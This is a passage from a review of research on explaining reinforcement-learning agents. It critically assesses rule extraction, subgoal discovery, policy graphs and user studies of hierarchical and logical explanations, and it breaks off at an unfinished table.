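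Coppens and colleagues first tried this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and some mud in the middle. If we ignore the mud, "go right unless you are in the last column" is a good rule in all 380 cells it covers. But if the program had recorded one good action at random for each cell, the rule would match only 52.5% of the records. The program instead recorded the set of good actions for each cell, and it found two rules: go right as far as the last column, then go up. These rules lead the agent through the mud in some rows, so a second stage replaced the first rule with six more specific ones that avoid it.

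They then applied the method to a neural agent that plays a Mario game. The agent observes 100 squares around Mario, each with 24 possible contents, including empty. From 50 recorded episodes, the program produced ten rules. One moves Mario right if there is a brick in one particular square and a red coin in another. Collecting a red coin earns a reward. Seven of the ten rules make Mario jump. Jumping is most often the best action, but he also has to move right to finish the level, and an agent that follows the ten rules plays badly.

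The second stage runs the network for another episode and finds the states where the rules give a different action. It adds these states to the data for the rule responsible and splits that rule into more specific ones. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules scored about as well as the network. However, one of them has seven conditions, three of which list things that a single square must not contain. The short list is easier to read but scores poorly. Coppens and colleagues suggest that users start with the general rules and look up the refinements when they need more detail, but they did not test this with readers.

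Similar scores also don't show that the rules and the network make the same decisions, since two players can finish a level with different moves. Coppens and colleagues compare only scores and don't report how often the actions match.

### How closely do extracted rules match the agent?

*Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) does report such a percentage. Its agents explore Wumpus World, a cave of 4 by 4 cells, where they have to find gold and leave without entering a cell that contains a pit or a monster. A breeze means that a neighbouring cell contains a pit, and a stench means that one contains the monster. Three of the agents are deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. The fourth is a logical program that the researchers wrote by hand.

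For each agent, Pawlicki and colleagues trained a decision tree on recorded decisions and turned each path through the tree into a rule. The trees predicted about 70% of decisions correctly on data not used for training. If errors occurred at random, a tree with 70% accuracy would correctly predict all 36 moves of a parcel delivery about three times in a million. Even a tree with 99% accuracy would do so only 70% of the time. Pawlicki and colleagues warn that the rules give a partial and possibly biased picture of the policy. The agent may never use some of the rules, and the rules may leave out some of its common decisions.

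The logical agent is a useful check because its real rules are known and readable. It works through 12 rules in order and remembers what it has learned about each cell. The tree received only the agent's current observations, not this memory, and produced nine rules. Under one of them, the agent turns whenever it feels a breeze and sees no gold, although the real agent can move forward in a breeze if it has already worked out that the cell ahead is safe. The program also has a rule for shooting the monster, but the agent rarely shot, so the extracted list has no such rule. Someone who read only the extracted rules would misunderstand the agent.

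Pawlicki and colleagues also compared the neural agents' rules with the logical agent's. Two rules match if they share at least 60% of their combined conditions. For example, "grab if there is a breeze and a glitter of gold" matches the same rule with the added condition "and you have not hit a wall", because they share two of three conditions. Among the three neural agents, those with more matching rules also won more often, and Pawlicki and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance can improve together. Their results on larger grids point the other way:

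| Grid | Rules of the best neural agent that match the logical agent's | Games won by the neural agent | Games won by the logical agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 × 4 | 7 of 15 | 43.66% | 49.99% |
| 5 × 5 | 12 of 16 | 27.60% | 55.58% |
| 6 × 6 | 15 of 17 | 19.36% | 60.53% |
| 7 × 7 | 16 of 17 | 15.21% | 64.43% |

On the largest grid, the two agents' rules look almost the same, yet the logical agent wins four times as often as the other. The extracted rules must be missing much of what makes it successful, likely including its memory of safe cells. The rules are also unstable, since the logical program gave nine rules in one experiment and seven in another on a grid of the same size.

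### Subgoals that are hard to avoid

In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) look for subgoals instead of rules. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, a task much like the parcel robot's. While a deep Q-network learns the task, a second network, called a world model, learns to predict what each action will do. The program can then simulate the agent without running it.

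For each state on the agent's route, the program runs many simulations in which the agent takes a few random actions and then follows the policy towards the goal. The state's importance is the share of simulations in which the agent comes back through it. Importance is low in the middle of an open room, where the agent can easily take another route, and high at the only door, because the agent has to go back through it. A state becomes a subgoal if its importance is above a threshold, set at the average for the route, and the next state's importance is below it.

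On a route of 20 steps, the program selected three subgoals: get the key, pass through the door and reach the goal. A person would probably have chosen the same three. The program can also fit the explanation to a user's mistake. If the user supplies the moves they expected the agent to make, the world model simulates them, and the program gives the first subgoal that these moves fail to reach as the explanation. For a user who was wrong about where the door was, it gave "pass through the door".

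To test whether the subgoals were useful, Sakai and colleagues gave a new agent extra rewards for reaching the key and the door. It learned the task significantly faster than an agent with rewards at two other states on the route. Adding a third subgoal made no significant difference, so they infer that the method finds the minimum needed to understand the route. But the experiment measured how fast an agent learned, and a state that is a good place for a reward may not help a person understand the route.

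Sakai and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate the explanations. Participants rated the subgoals higher than random states from the route, and more concise than the whole route. When asked whether they could predict the agent's route, they gave the subgoals 3.38 out of 5, but they never had to make a prediction. They already knew that the agent had to pick up the key and then go through the door, so the subgoals mainly told them where the key and door were.

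Such subgoals may also reveal more about the task than about the network, because any agent that solves the task has to get the key and pass the door. The parcel robot's key always starts in the same cell, so a flat policy could have learned to visit that cell without responding to the key. "It is getting the key" would then predict the robot's route correctly only until somebody moved the key. A hierarchical robot's worker could make the same mistake, but *fetch-key* would then appear in the log as unfinished.

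The method can also miss important decisions. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a motorway interchange where a driver who takes a wrong turn may have no way back. The simulated agent rarely returns, so the interchange gets low importance. They suggest measuring the loss of expected reward instead in such cases.

### Grouping states into a graph

A graph can show both what the agent does and what it is likely to do next. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs, in which each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike. An arrow between two nodes gives an action and the probability that it leads from one group to the other. Their program builds the graph as follows:

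1. It groups recorded states by the action that the policy takes in them.
2. Within each group, it measures how much each yes-or-no feature, such as "the robot holds the key", affects the expected reward.
3. It splits the group with the largest such effect into states with and without that feature, and repeats this until all the effects are small.
4. It counts how often the agent moved from each group to each other group.

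The size of an effect is |q₀ − q₁| √(p₀p₁), where q₀ and q₁ are the average expected rewards without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states without and with it. Suppose the parcel robot holds the key in half of the states where it steps west. If its expected reward averages 0.80 with the key and 0.70 without, the effect is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the threshold were 0.02, the program would split the group, and a user could see that stepping west with the key and stepping west without it belong to different parts of the task.

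The grouping uses expected reward as a sign of similar behaviour, but two states can have the same expected reward even when the agent is about to take quite different routes from them. The arrows are approximate too. If 40 of the 50 states in a group lead to the door and ten lead to the parcel, the graph shows an 80% chance of going to the door, even though the next step from any particular state may be certain. Topin and Veloso accept this error and report that the graphs work well in practice.

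*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that Topin and Veloso evaluated their graphs computationally. The explanations grew linearly in size while the number of states grew exponentially. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people can use the graphs.

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, object that the nodes have no descriptions in words, so a user can interpret little beyond the graph's shape. In CAPS, the user first supplies predicates such as "the car is moving fast". The program records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and sorts the states into a tree of groups, with more and smaller groups at each lower level. It then picks the level with the lowest total of three numbers: the error in the graph's expected rewards, the average uncertainty about the action within a group, and a penalty α for each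 group. With α = 0.05, a graph with ten groups has to reduce the sum of the other two numbers by more than 0.3 to beat a graph with four. Users can also choose a larger or smaller graph. The program then labels each group using the user's predicates.

McCalmon and colleagues report that their graphs matched the agents about as accurately as those from two earlier methods. Users given one of their graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. The earlier graphs had no labels in words, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

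### Summaries of what a team does

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise the behaviour of several robots as sequences of whole tasks, such as rescuing a victim or fighting a fire. Each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. After a run, their program merges each robot's sequence of completed tasks into one diagram. If robot 1 did task A and then helped with C, while robot 2 did B and then helped with C, the diagram shows that A and B came before C but doesn't specify the order of A and B.

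These diagrams are much smaller than abstract policy graphs. For nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram had eight nodes, while the policy graphs, one per robot, had 534 nodes in total. However, each diagram covers only one run, while the graphs covered 100.

In the first of two studies, 20 people used both kinds of summary to answer questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task had to come before another. The new summaries consisted of a table showing which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about order. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 with the graphs. They rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness, not for understanding or satisfaction.

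The second study tested answers to users' questions with 21 people. The program answers "when", "why not" and "what" questions by comparing recorded runs. For example, if a user asks why robots 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only A is done, the program might answer that B may need to be completed first. The baseline adapted an older method to each robot separately and combined the results, without marking anything as uncertain. Participants answered significantly more questions of all three types correctly with the new explanations than with the baseline, and rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales.

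However, some of the questions mainly tested reading. In one printed example, the explanation lists two tasks that will follow and one that may follow once robot 2 has checked the stairs. The participant then has to select all the tasks that could follow, so the explanation already contains the answer. The "why not" questions were more demanding, because participants read why a robot had failed on one map and then had to predict whether it would succeed on another.

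Both studies compare one post-hoc explanation with another. Neither includes a hierarchical or relational agent, or a group without explanations. They show that people can use task-level explanations of policies with no built-in hierarchy, but they don't test whether built-in explanations would have worked better.

The summaries also become less useful when behaviour varies. With nine robots and seven tasks, each of the 100 recorded runs produced a different diagram, so no single diagram describes what the team usually does. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when robots do a task listed 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

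### What building the structure in still offers

People still have to choose the vocabulary for an explanation extracted from a trained policy. McCalmon and colleagues ask users for predicates, Boggess and colleagues use expert knowledge to select relevant facts, and Coppens and colleagues rely on the game's own names for objects. But people can choose these words after training, so a poor choice harms the explanation without affecting the agent's performance, and different users can have different explanations of the same agent.

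Built-in structure is more useful when a user needs to know what determined a decision. The parcel robot's log records the option the manager chose, while an extracted subgoal is inferred from behaviour. An extracted account is also least reliable in situations that differ from the recorded ones, which may be when a user needs it most. This advantage applies only to the manager's choices, because the worker's moves may be as hard to explain as a flat policy's.

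A program could also combine the two approaches by extracting rules from the worker for *fetch-key* instead of from a flat policy for the whole task. The rules would still be approximate, but they would need checking in far fewer situations.

Correcting a mistaken rule changes what a rule-based agent does, but editing a rule extracted from a network has no effect on the network. A designer could get around this by letting the extracted rules control the agent instead, as Coppens and colleagues did when they tested their refined Mario rules. The rules would then be the policy, so nobody would have to ask how closely they match it, but users would have to read the long list instead of the short one.

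## Do people understand an agent better when told its subgoals?

If one subgoal explains dozens of moves, people should find an agent easier to follow when it announces its subgoals. A handful of experiments are relevant, but most measured how well people did a task with the agent or which explanations they preferred. Very few checked whether people could predict what the agent would do next.

### Announcing subgoals to a teammate

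The most direct recent test is Fernandes and Sardinha's *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They used Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, and serve the soup. Each participant controlled one cook, and a hierarchical agent called HA2 controlled the other.

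HA2's manager chooses among twelve named subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", "place onion in pot" and "serve soup". A worker for the chosen subtask then picks the cook's next primitive action. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), which introduced HA2, examined whether such an agent makes human-agent teams perform better and more fluently. That work did not examine explanation, but because the subtasks were named, Fernandes and Sardinha could generate explanations without further training.

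They trained their own manager by having it play with a copy of itself. As Fernandes and Sardinha describe, each copy could see which subtask the other had chosen. The manager also chooses afresh at every time step. It may pick the same subtask many times in a row, but nothing commits it to finishing one. In a pilot study, people who saw every choice found the messages excessive and confusing. The researchers therefore limited explanations to four occasions:

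- the human was blocking the agent's path;
- the agent had chosen a subtask that was essential to making the soup;
- the agent had travelled a set distance since the last explanation;
- the manager had switched to a new subtask.

Explanations came at least six seconds apart, so an 80-second session could include at most about 14. A typical one was "I want to put onion in pot". The 38 participants read these messages on the screen, heard a synthetic voice speak them, or played without explanations. Everyone played four sessions in the same kitchen.

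The group without explanations scored 125.00 on average, and the two groups with explanations together averaged 114.17, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 11.20 points per session in the audio group, 8.00 in the text group and 5.39 in the group without explanations, but these differences weren't significant either (p = 0.236). Mental workload, ratings of the agent and ratings of the teamwork were also similar across the groups.

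The experiment was too small to show that explanations make no difference. The 95% confidence interval for their effect on the score, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 25 points worse to about 4 points better. Explanations could therefore have lowered players' scores by a fifth or raised them slightly.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people form a mental model faster, even if experienced players score the same with or without them. The learning rates are weak evidence for this. The groups with explanations improved faster but did not finish ahead, so they had probably started further behind and had more room to improve. They may have started behind by chance, or because the messages distracted them at first. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until later sessions, so the messages are less likely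 to have distracted them at first or helped them learn faster.

More importantly, the experiment did not measure comprehension, because players never had to name the agent's current subtask or predict the next one. A player could have understood the agent perfectly without scoring higher, or scored well while ignoring it. To test comprehension, a researcher could pause the game, ask the player what the agent is about to do, and check the answer against the manager's choice.

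Even an attentive player could have been misled, because the manager sometimes dropped a subtask midway. Suppose the agent announces that it is going to put an onion in the pot, and two seconds later the manager sends it for a dish instead. The message was faithful when the player heard it but is now a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the six-second gap prevents the program from correcting it straight away. Fernandes and Sardinha noticed such mismatches and suspect they made the agent seem more artificial. The audio group tended to rate the agent as less human-like and less trustworthy, though neither difference was significant (p = 0.081 and p = 0.100).

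A penalty for switching subtasks, like the one used to keep learned options from shrinking, might make the announcements more reliable. But a cook sometimes has good reason to change plans when a human teammate does something unexpected, so a manager that kept to its announcements could be worse to work with, even though it would be easier to predict.

### When the score depends on the explanation

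Subgoal displays had a clearer benefit in a simulated recycling plant. In *Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning For A Cooperative Sorting Task* (Madsen and Adamik, 2021), 40 people sorted coloured cans from a conveyor belt alongside a robot arm. The person was responsible for yellow and green cans, and the robot for green and red ones. A correct sort earned a point and a mistake lost one, and both counted double for the robot. The robot had a 30% chance of misjudging each can's colour, and it couldn't pick up cans lying on their sides. To score well, people therefore had to leave the robot the cans it would sort correctly and take the others themselves.

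A screen beside the robot showed each of four groups something different:

- One group saw only the camera's view of the belt.
- A second group saw a rectangle around the can that the robot would take next, with an arrow to the bin it had chosen.
- A third group saw numbers for the order in which the robot would take the cans, and short notes on why it would leave others, for example because they were out of reach.
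- The last group saw both the graphics and the text.

The rectangle and arrow amount to a subgoal, since they show which can the robot will take and where it will put it. They could also reveal a mistake before the robot made it. If an arrow ran from a green can to the red bin, the player had a few seconds to take the can first.

The group with graphics scored 47.9 on average, significantly higher than the 37 scored by the group without explanations, which saw only the camera's view. Neither of the other two groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. Participants who saw graphics, with or without text, rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than those without explanations did. Trust in the robot fell during the game in all four groups, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

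Madsen and Adamik concede the main weakness, which is that a good score depended on the explanations only because of how they had set up the game. Players earned more by letting the robot work when it was right, so the scoring favoured anyone who could tell what it was about to do. The result still has some value, because a real worker might also gain from knowing which can to leave. But it shows only that people can use a subgoal display when their score depends on it.

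A less obvious problem is that the groups were filled at different times. The first 20 participants saw either the graphics or the text, and the next 20 saw either both or neither. The only significant difference in scores is therefore between an earlier group and a later one, and a change in who volunteered or how the sessions ran could explain part of it.

It is also unclear how the graphics helped. If they worked by exposing the robot's mistakes, players who saw them should have intercepted more misjudged cans. Madsen and Adamik recorded this fully for only two groups. Players with both kinds of explanation intercepted 11.9 on average and players with none intercepted 10.2, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.122). Some participants said afterwards that they had ignored the screen and still done well.

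Finally, Madsen and Adamik programmed the robot in the experiment by hand. They intended to replace the program with a learned three-level hierarchy, but never tested the complete hierarchy because one of the lowest-level policies, which had to time the grasp on the moving belt, succeeded only about 15% of the time. Their experiment therefore tested a way of displaying subgoals, and a learned manager's subgoals might be less stable or harder to draw.

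The two experiments are consistent with each other. In the recycling game, the screen showed players information they needed but couldn't see from the belt. In the kitchen, a player could probably guess where a cook carrying an onion was going. Announcing a subgoal probably helps more when the agent's movements don't already reveal it.

### Explaining the decisions of a hierarchical tutor

*Improving Student-System Interaction Through Data-driven Explanations* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies a tutoring program that teaches probability to university students. Its policy has two levels. For each problem, the upper level decides whether the student will watch the tutor solve it, solve it alone, or solve it with the tutor. When they solve it together, the lower level decides whether the tutor gives each step or asks the student for it.

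The program learned this policy from the records of 1,147 earlier students. Its reward was a student's learning gain,

gain = (test score after − test score before) / √(1 − test score before),

with scores between 0 and 1. A student who goes from 0.64 to 0.70 has a gain of 0.06/0.6 = 0.10, which Zhou and colleagues would report as 10.

The researchers wrote two kinds of explanation. The first gives a general benefit of the tutor's decision, for example that the tutor will solve the next problem to save the student time. The second is meant to explain why the policy made that decision. Since the policy was not readable, the researchers trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to imitate it. They picked out the facts that appeared most often near the top of the trees, such as the average time the student spent on a step, and wrote sentences about them.

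These sentences may not have been faithful. The forest predicted 87.6% of the lower level's decisions but only 64.9% of the upper level's. When several facts were available for an explanation, the tutor chose one at random. A student could therefore learn correctly that the tutor would solve the next problem but receive a reason that had little to do with that decision.

Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments in a discrete mathematics course. In each one, the control group's tutor chose at random whether to ask for a step or give it, and did not explain anything.

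| Students in the analysis | What the other group had | Learning gain, compared with control | Correct first attempts, compared with control |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 81 | The learned policy, no explanations | 14.3 and 0.2 | No significant difference |
| 85 | Random decisions at both levels, with general explanations | No significant difference | 80.5% and 80.6% |
| 80 | The learned policy, with explanations based on it | 12.3 and −5.3 | 86.5% and 80.6% |

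Only the second experiment tested explanations without the learned policy, and it showed no benefit. However, the tutor's decisions were random, so there was no real reason behind them to explain. The third experiment showed clear benefits, but it changed the policy and the explanations together, so it can't show which was responsible.

To separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the explanations, Zhou and colleagues pooled students from all three experiments. The learned policy was associated with higher learning gains, while explanations had no significant effect on learning. Students who received explanations did spend less time on the task and ask for fewer hints. Among students with the learned policy, those with explanations took 1.89 hours and those without took 2.19.

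The researchers treat fewer hints as a sign of autonomy and the shorter time as a sign of greater efficiency. Both interpretations are reasonable but uncertain. The researchers note that disengaged students often rush to finish, so less time isn't good in itself, although the students given explanations answered no less accurately. The pooled groups also came from separate experiments over two semesters, and the two groups given explanations received different kinds.

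The experiments didn't measure whether students understood the tutor. They tested students on probability, which students could learn well even if the tutor's decisions made no sense to them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how students interpreted the messages, or whether their interpretations affected the benefits. The experiments also didn't include a learned flat policy. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the hierarchical policy taught students better than a learned flat one, but neither tutor explained its decisions.

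### Giving the general reason before the details

A hierarchy can also organise the explanation itself. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) asked people recruited online to imagine that an earthquake had trapped them in an office building. A robot that knew the building's current state guided them out. Its route often looked strange to someone who remembered the building from before the earthquake, so the robot had to explain what had changed.

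Ten things could have changed, and Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama grouped the details under five broader explanations. For example, a power cut had put the lift out of service and activated a lock on one of the doors. The robot started with the power cut and added details only if the person still didn't understand its plan. The researchers call the broader explanations options and used reinforcement learning to choose among them. Here an option is something to tell the person, whereas in earlier sections it was a behaviour the robot carries out.

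After each explanation, participants worked out the next action in the plan, wrote down what they thought the robot intended, and judged whether it was acting as they expected. The researchers inserted 3 random actions among 36 so that participants would have some worth questioning. They recruited 68 people and kept 54 responses, after removing any that had a wrong answer to a check question or took more than four minutes.

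They compared their method with two earlier ones. One spreads the details out over the course of the plan, and the other gives them in an order that people find natural.

| | Hierarchical | Spread out | Ordered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Actions that participants questioned (3 were random) | 3.17 | 4.71 | 7.16 |
| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Participants also reported the lowest mental workload with the hierarchical explanations. The first two rows are hard to interpret as evidence of understanding. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe the 94.4% as the share of responses that their method matched (51 out of 54). If so, it measures how well the program captured what people wanted to hear, not how well people predicted the robot. The average of 3.17 questioned actions is close to the right number, but it doesn't show that people questioned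 the right actions.

The last row shows that the hierarchical method gave fewer than half as many explanations, so people may simply have liked having less to read. A hierarchy is supposed to make explanations brief by replacing several separate facts with one, such as "the power is out", but a program could also be brief by giving just the four most important details. Only a comparison with such a program would show whether the grouping itself helps. The study also had no group without explanations, and none of its methods explained a flat policy.

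### Hierarchical and flat explanations side by side

The closest comparison of hierarchical with flat explanations comes from outside reinforcement learning. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervised model that decides what a robot should do in a conversation with several people. The model learned from labelled recordings of conversations instead of from reward, and its levels are stages of a single decision rather than subgoals that last over time.

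The flat version of the model chooses in one step among ten combinations, such as asking the whole group a follow-up question. The hierarchical version, which the researchers explained to people, first decides whether to address one person or everyone, then whether to start a topic or respond to one, and finally what kind of remark to make. In tests on three sets of recordings, the hierarchy did not significantly affect how accurately the model predicted the right behaviour.

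Both versions are neural networks, so the explanations are post hoc. The researchers trained decision trees to imitate the networks, one tree for the flat version and one for each decision in the hierarchical version. GPT-5.4, a large language model, then turned the path through the tree or trees into about 150 words of plain language.

Twenty people watched 14 short clips of the robot talking with two others, and their first task was to rate explanations. On a standard satisfaction scale, the hierarchical explanations averaged 3.59 and the flat ones 3.34. On the researchers' own questions, the averages were 4.28 and 4.18. Neither difference was significant, although according to the paper's abstract, participants rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful.

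In another task, participants saw both explanations of the same decision and chose the one that fitted the robot's behaviour better. Each person made four choices, 80 in total. They chose the hierarchical explanation 45 times, the flat one 23 times, both 7 times and neither 5 times. The preference for the hierarchical explanation was significant (p = 0.014).

The researchers also tested whether explanations helped participants predict the robot's next decision. They stopped a clip just before the robot spoke, showed an explanation of that decision with the decision removed, and asked whom the robot would address and what kind of remark it would make. Participants made the same predictions for other clips without an explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation.

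This is the right kind of test, but it was small. Each participant made only two predictions with each kind of explanation, for a total of 40 per kind, so even a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. Nigro and colleagues point out that several replies are often reasonable at the same moment in a conversation, so the predictions may have been too difficult for any explanation to help much. They also suggest that explanations may make people feel they understand the robot better without giving them a more accurate mental model.

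The explanation format also favoured the hierarchical model. In every explanation, GPT-5.4 had to say separately whom the robot addressed and what it said. The hierarchical model makes these decisions separately and has a tree for each. The flat model makes one joint decision, so GPT-5.4 had to divide a single path between two answers. Some of the preference for the hierarchical model may therefore be due to the format.

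The fluent wording may also have concealed errors. In one printed example, the flat model's explanation includes the reason that the conversation had continued for a while without becoming repetitive, but no condition on the tree's path concerns repetition. Participants had no way to notice this because the sentence sounds as plausible as the others.

A second study put the two models in a real robot, which talked with six pairs of people. Participants gave the hierarchical model slightly higher average ratings on all six questions (for example, 4.00 against 3.33 for usefulness), but none of the differences was significant. These ratings concern how the robot behaved in conversation, so they don't add to the evidence about explanations.

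### A goal or a belief as the reason

An explanation of why the parcel robot walks towards the key can give a goal ("I want to open the door") or a belief about the world ("the door is shut"). A hierarchical policy readily supplies goals, and the conditions of a logical rule supply beliefs. Researchers compared the two kinds of explanation in older studies of belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, usually written by hand.

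In *Do You Get It?*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010) had 30 people rate how useful and how natural different types of explanation were for an agent's actions. The preferred type depended on the action. An agent that always explains its actions by giving its current subgoal would therefore sometimes give a less useful explanation than it could.

The preferred reason also depends on the listener. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) had a robot explain actions that helped people manage diabetes. Among 19 children and 19 adults, the adults had a significantly stronger tendency to prefer goals as reasons. Both studies measured only preferences, but they give designers some grounds for combining named subgoals with readable conditions, so that an agent can offer either kind of reason.

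### Preference, performance and understanding

The most favourable evidence concerns which explanations people prefer. In HiBRIDGE, people chose explanations with several levels over flat ones, and people often welcome goals as reasons. People who rated HEX-RL's explanations in text adventures also favoured those that linked actions to later goals, but only on one question. None of these results comes from comparing a learned hierarchical agent with a learned flat one.

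The effect on performance depended on what people could do with the information. Players scored higher with a display of the robot's next can when the scoring rewarded them for knowing it. The cooking game showed no detectable benefit, but there the agent's movements probably revealed much of the same information. In the tutoring experiments, the gains in learning came from the policy.

There is hardly any evidence on understanding. The only clear test of prediction found no benefit from either hierarchical or flat explanations, but it was too small to rule one out, and it used a conversation model without subgoals. It is still plausible that people understand a reinforcement-learning agent better when they know its subgoals, but these experiments have not tested this directly.

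## Do people understand and use learned logical rules?

Researchers have tested logical rules on people against a stricter standard than most of the subgoal studies used. In 1988 Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, sorted learning programs into three grades. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner also teaches the result to people, who must then perform better than if they had studied the training data alone.

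NLRL, DERRL and NUDGE are strong learners in Michie's grading because they print their rules, but their developers did not test whether anyone learned from those rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends Michie's top grade as a goal for programs that do science, because an experiment can settle whether people can use what the program finds.

### A rule that students could use but not find

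In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) reported the first program to reach the ultra-strong grade. They measured the comprehensibility of a set of rules by the average accuracy with which people apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, an approach borrowed from school reading tests.

The test used made-up chemistry facts structured like a family tree, with substances in place of people. The hidden concept, "exothermic", had the same structure as "grandparent". Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, found four rules for it from a few positive and negative examples.

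The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic and Prolog, a logic programming language. One group of 22 first tried to work out the concept from the same examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer, but only one was right. The other 21 students in this group then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. A second group of 21 saw the rules without first trying to find them and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower, so practice with the test can't account for most of the improvement.

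The unaided score is surprisingly low. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held for a given pair, so guessing should have earned about 2.5 points. Many students had probably given up on some questions, and part of the improvement may come from their being more willing to answer. Still, 5.24 is far above guessing. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they couldn't discover, at least if they can already read Prolog.

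Muggleton and colleagues also studied what makes rules harder to follow. They gave 78 students rules for the family relations grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The relation being defined was always called p. Some students saw familiar words such as "mother" in the rules' conditions, and others saw only q1 and q2. Half the problems also used an invented predicate, p1, which meant "parent". With p1, the definition of great-grandparent takes three rules instead of eight.

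This large saving made little difference. Only great-grandparent showed a hint of a benefit (p = 0.09), and only among students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. Familiar names made the rules easier to follow. Students who worked out what the relation meant also did much better. For ancestor, they scored 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for students who gave a wrong name.

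The direction of causation is unclear, since working through the questions may have helped students recognise the relation. But the result suggests that invented predicates like NLRL's pred1 make rules harder to understand than one would expect from the length of the rules.

### Two ways to write down a winning strategy

Unlike "exothermic", which is a classification, an agent's policy has to choose actions. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) tested learned rules for playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Michie's MENACE, which Ai and colleagues call the earliest reinforcement-learning system, used matchboxes to learn the same game.

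The researchers started from MIGO, an inductive logic programming system that learns by playing against a perfect opponent. Its designers give it only the rules for legal moves and a way to recognise a won or drawn board. MIGO uses its successes to learn rules for winning in one, two and three moves.

Suppose X holds the top-left and middle-left squares, O holds the top-middle and bottom-left squares, and it is X's turn. X can win in two moves by taking the centre. Under MIGO's rule, a move wins in two if the opponent can't win immediately afterwards and can't stop the player from winning on the next turn. To apply this rule, a person has to imagine each of O's four possible replies and look for a winning move after every one.

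Ai and colleagues therefore built a variant called MIPlain. It has one more predicate, which counts a player's pairs. A pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain also learns from games it failed to win, and it prefers rules that take less computation to apply. It learned these rules, given here in words:

- **Win in one:** make a move that completes a line.
- **Win in two:** make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
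- **Win in three:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent's block leaves a board you can win in two.

In the example, taking the centre gives X a pair in the middle row and another on a diagonal, while O has none. O can block only one of them, so X can win on the next turn. A player can see this by counting pairs instead of searching through O's replies.

The position one turn earlier in the same game illustrates the three-move rule. X holds only the top-left square and O only the top-middle one. If X takes the middle-left square, X has one pair and O has to block it at the bottom left, which produces the board above.

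### Learning with and without explanations

Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. Their participants were undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited online. Explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers think that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the children received more information than they could take in.

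The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses, designed to make the task less familiar. The nine squares become territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every winning line in the original game corresponds to an island or a resource, so MIPlain's strategy still works, but players can no longer see the lines.

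After an introduction to the rules and to the idea of pairs, each participant went through these stages:

1. In the first test, they chose the best move in 15 positions, five each at one, two and three moves from a win.
2. In training, they chose between two moves in nine further positions and then saw which was right.
3. In the second test, they chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.
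4. Some participants then described in writing the strategy behind six of their moves.

The two groups differed only in their training. One saw just the correct answer, while the other also saw text and pictures explaining why the right move worked and what could follow from the wrong one. Ai and colleagues produced the text by translating MIPlain's rules into English, with some adjustment by hand, and applying them to the position on the screen.

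The study recruited 90 people online. The main analysis covers 58 of them, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first test were close to average. It excludes people who already played well or seemed to struggle with the interface.

| Moves needed to win | Effect of explanations on the second test |
|---|---|
| One | No significant difference |
| Two | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Worse than learning alone (p = 0.005) |

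In the three-move positions, the two groups started at the same level. The group with explanations then got worse and played worse than the group without them, even though MIPlain's three-move rule is a correct account of how to win.

The written answers give some idea of how well people did at each depth. Thirty online participants, 15 in each group, explained six moves each. From the accuracies that Ai and colleagues report for good and poor answers, one can work out how many of these moves were right:

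| Moves needed to win | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
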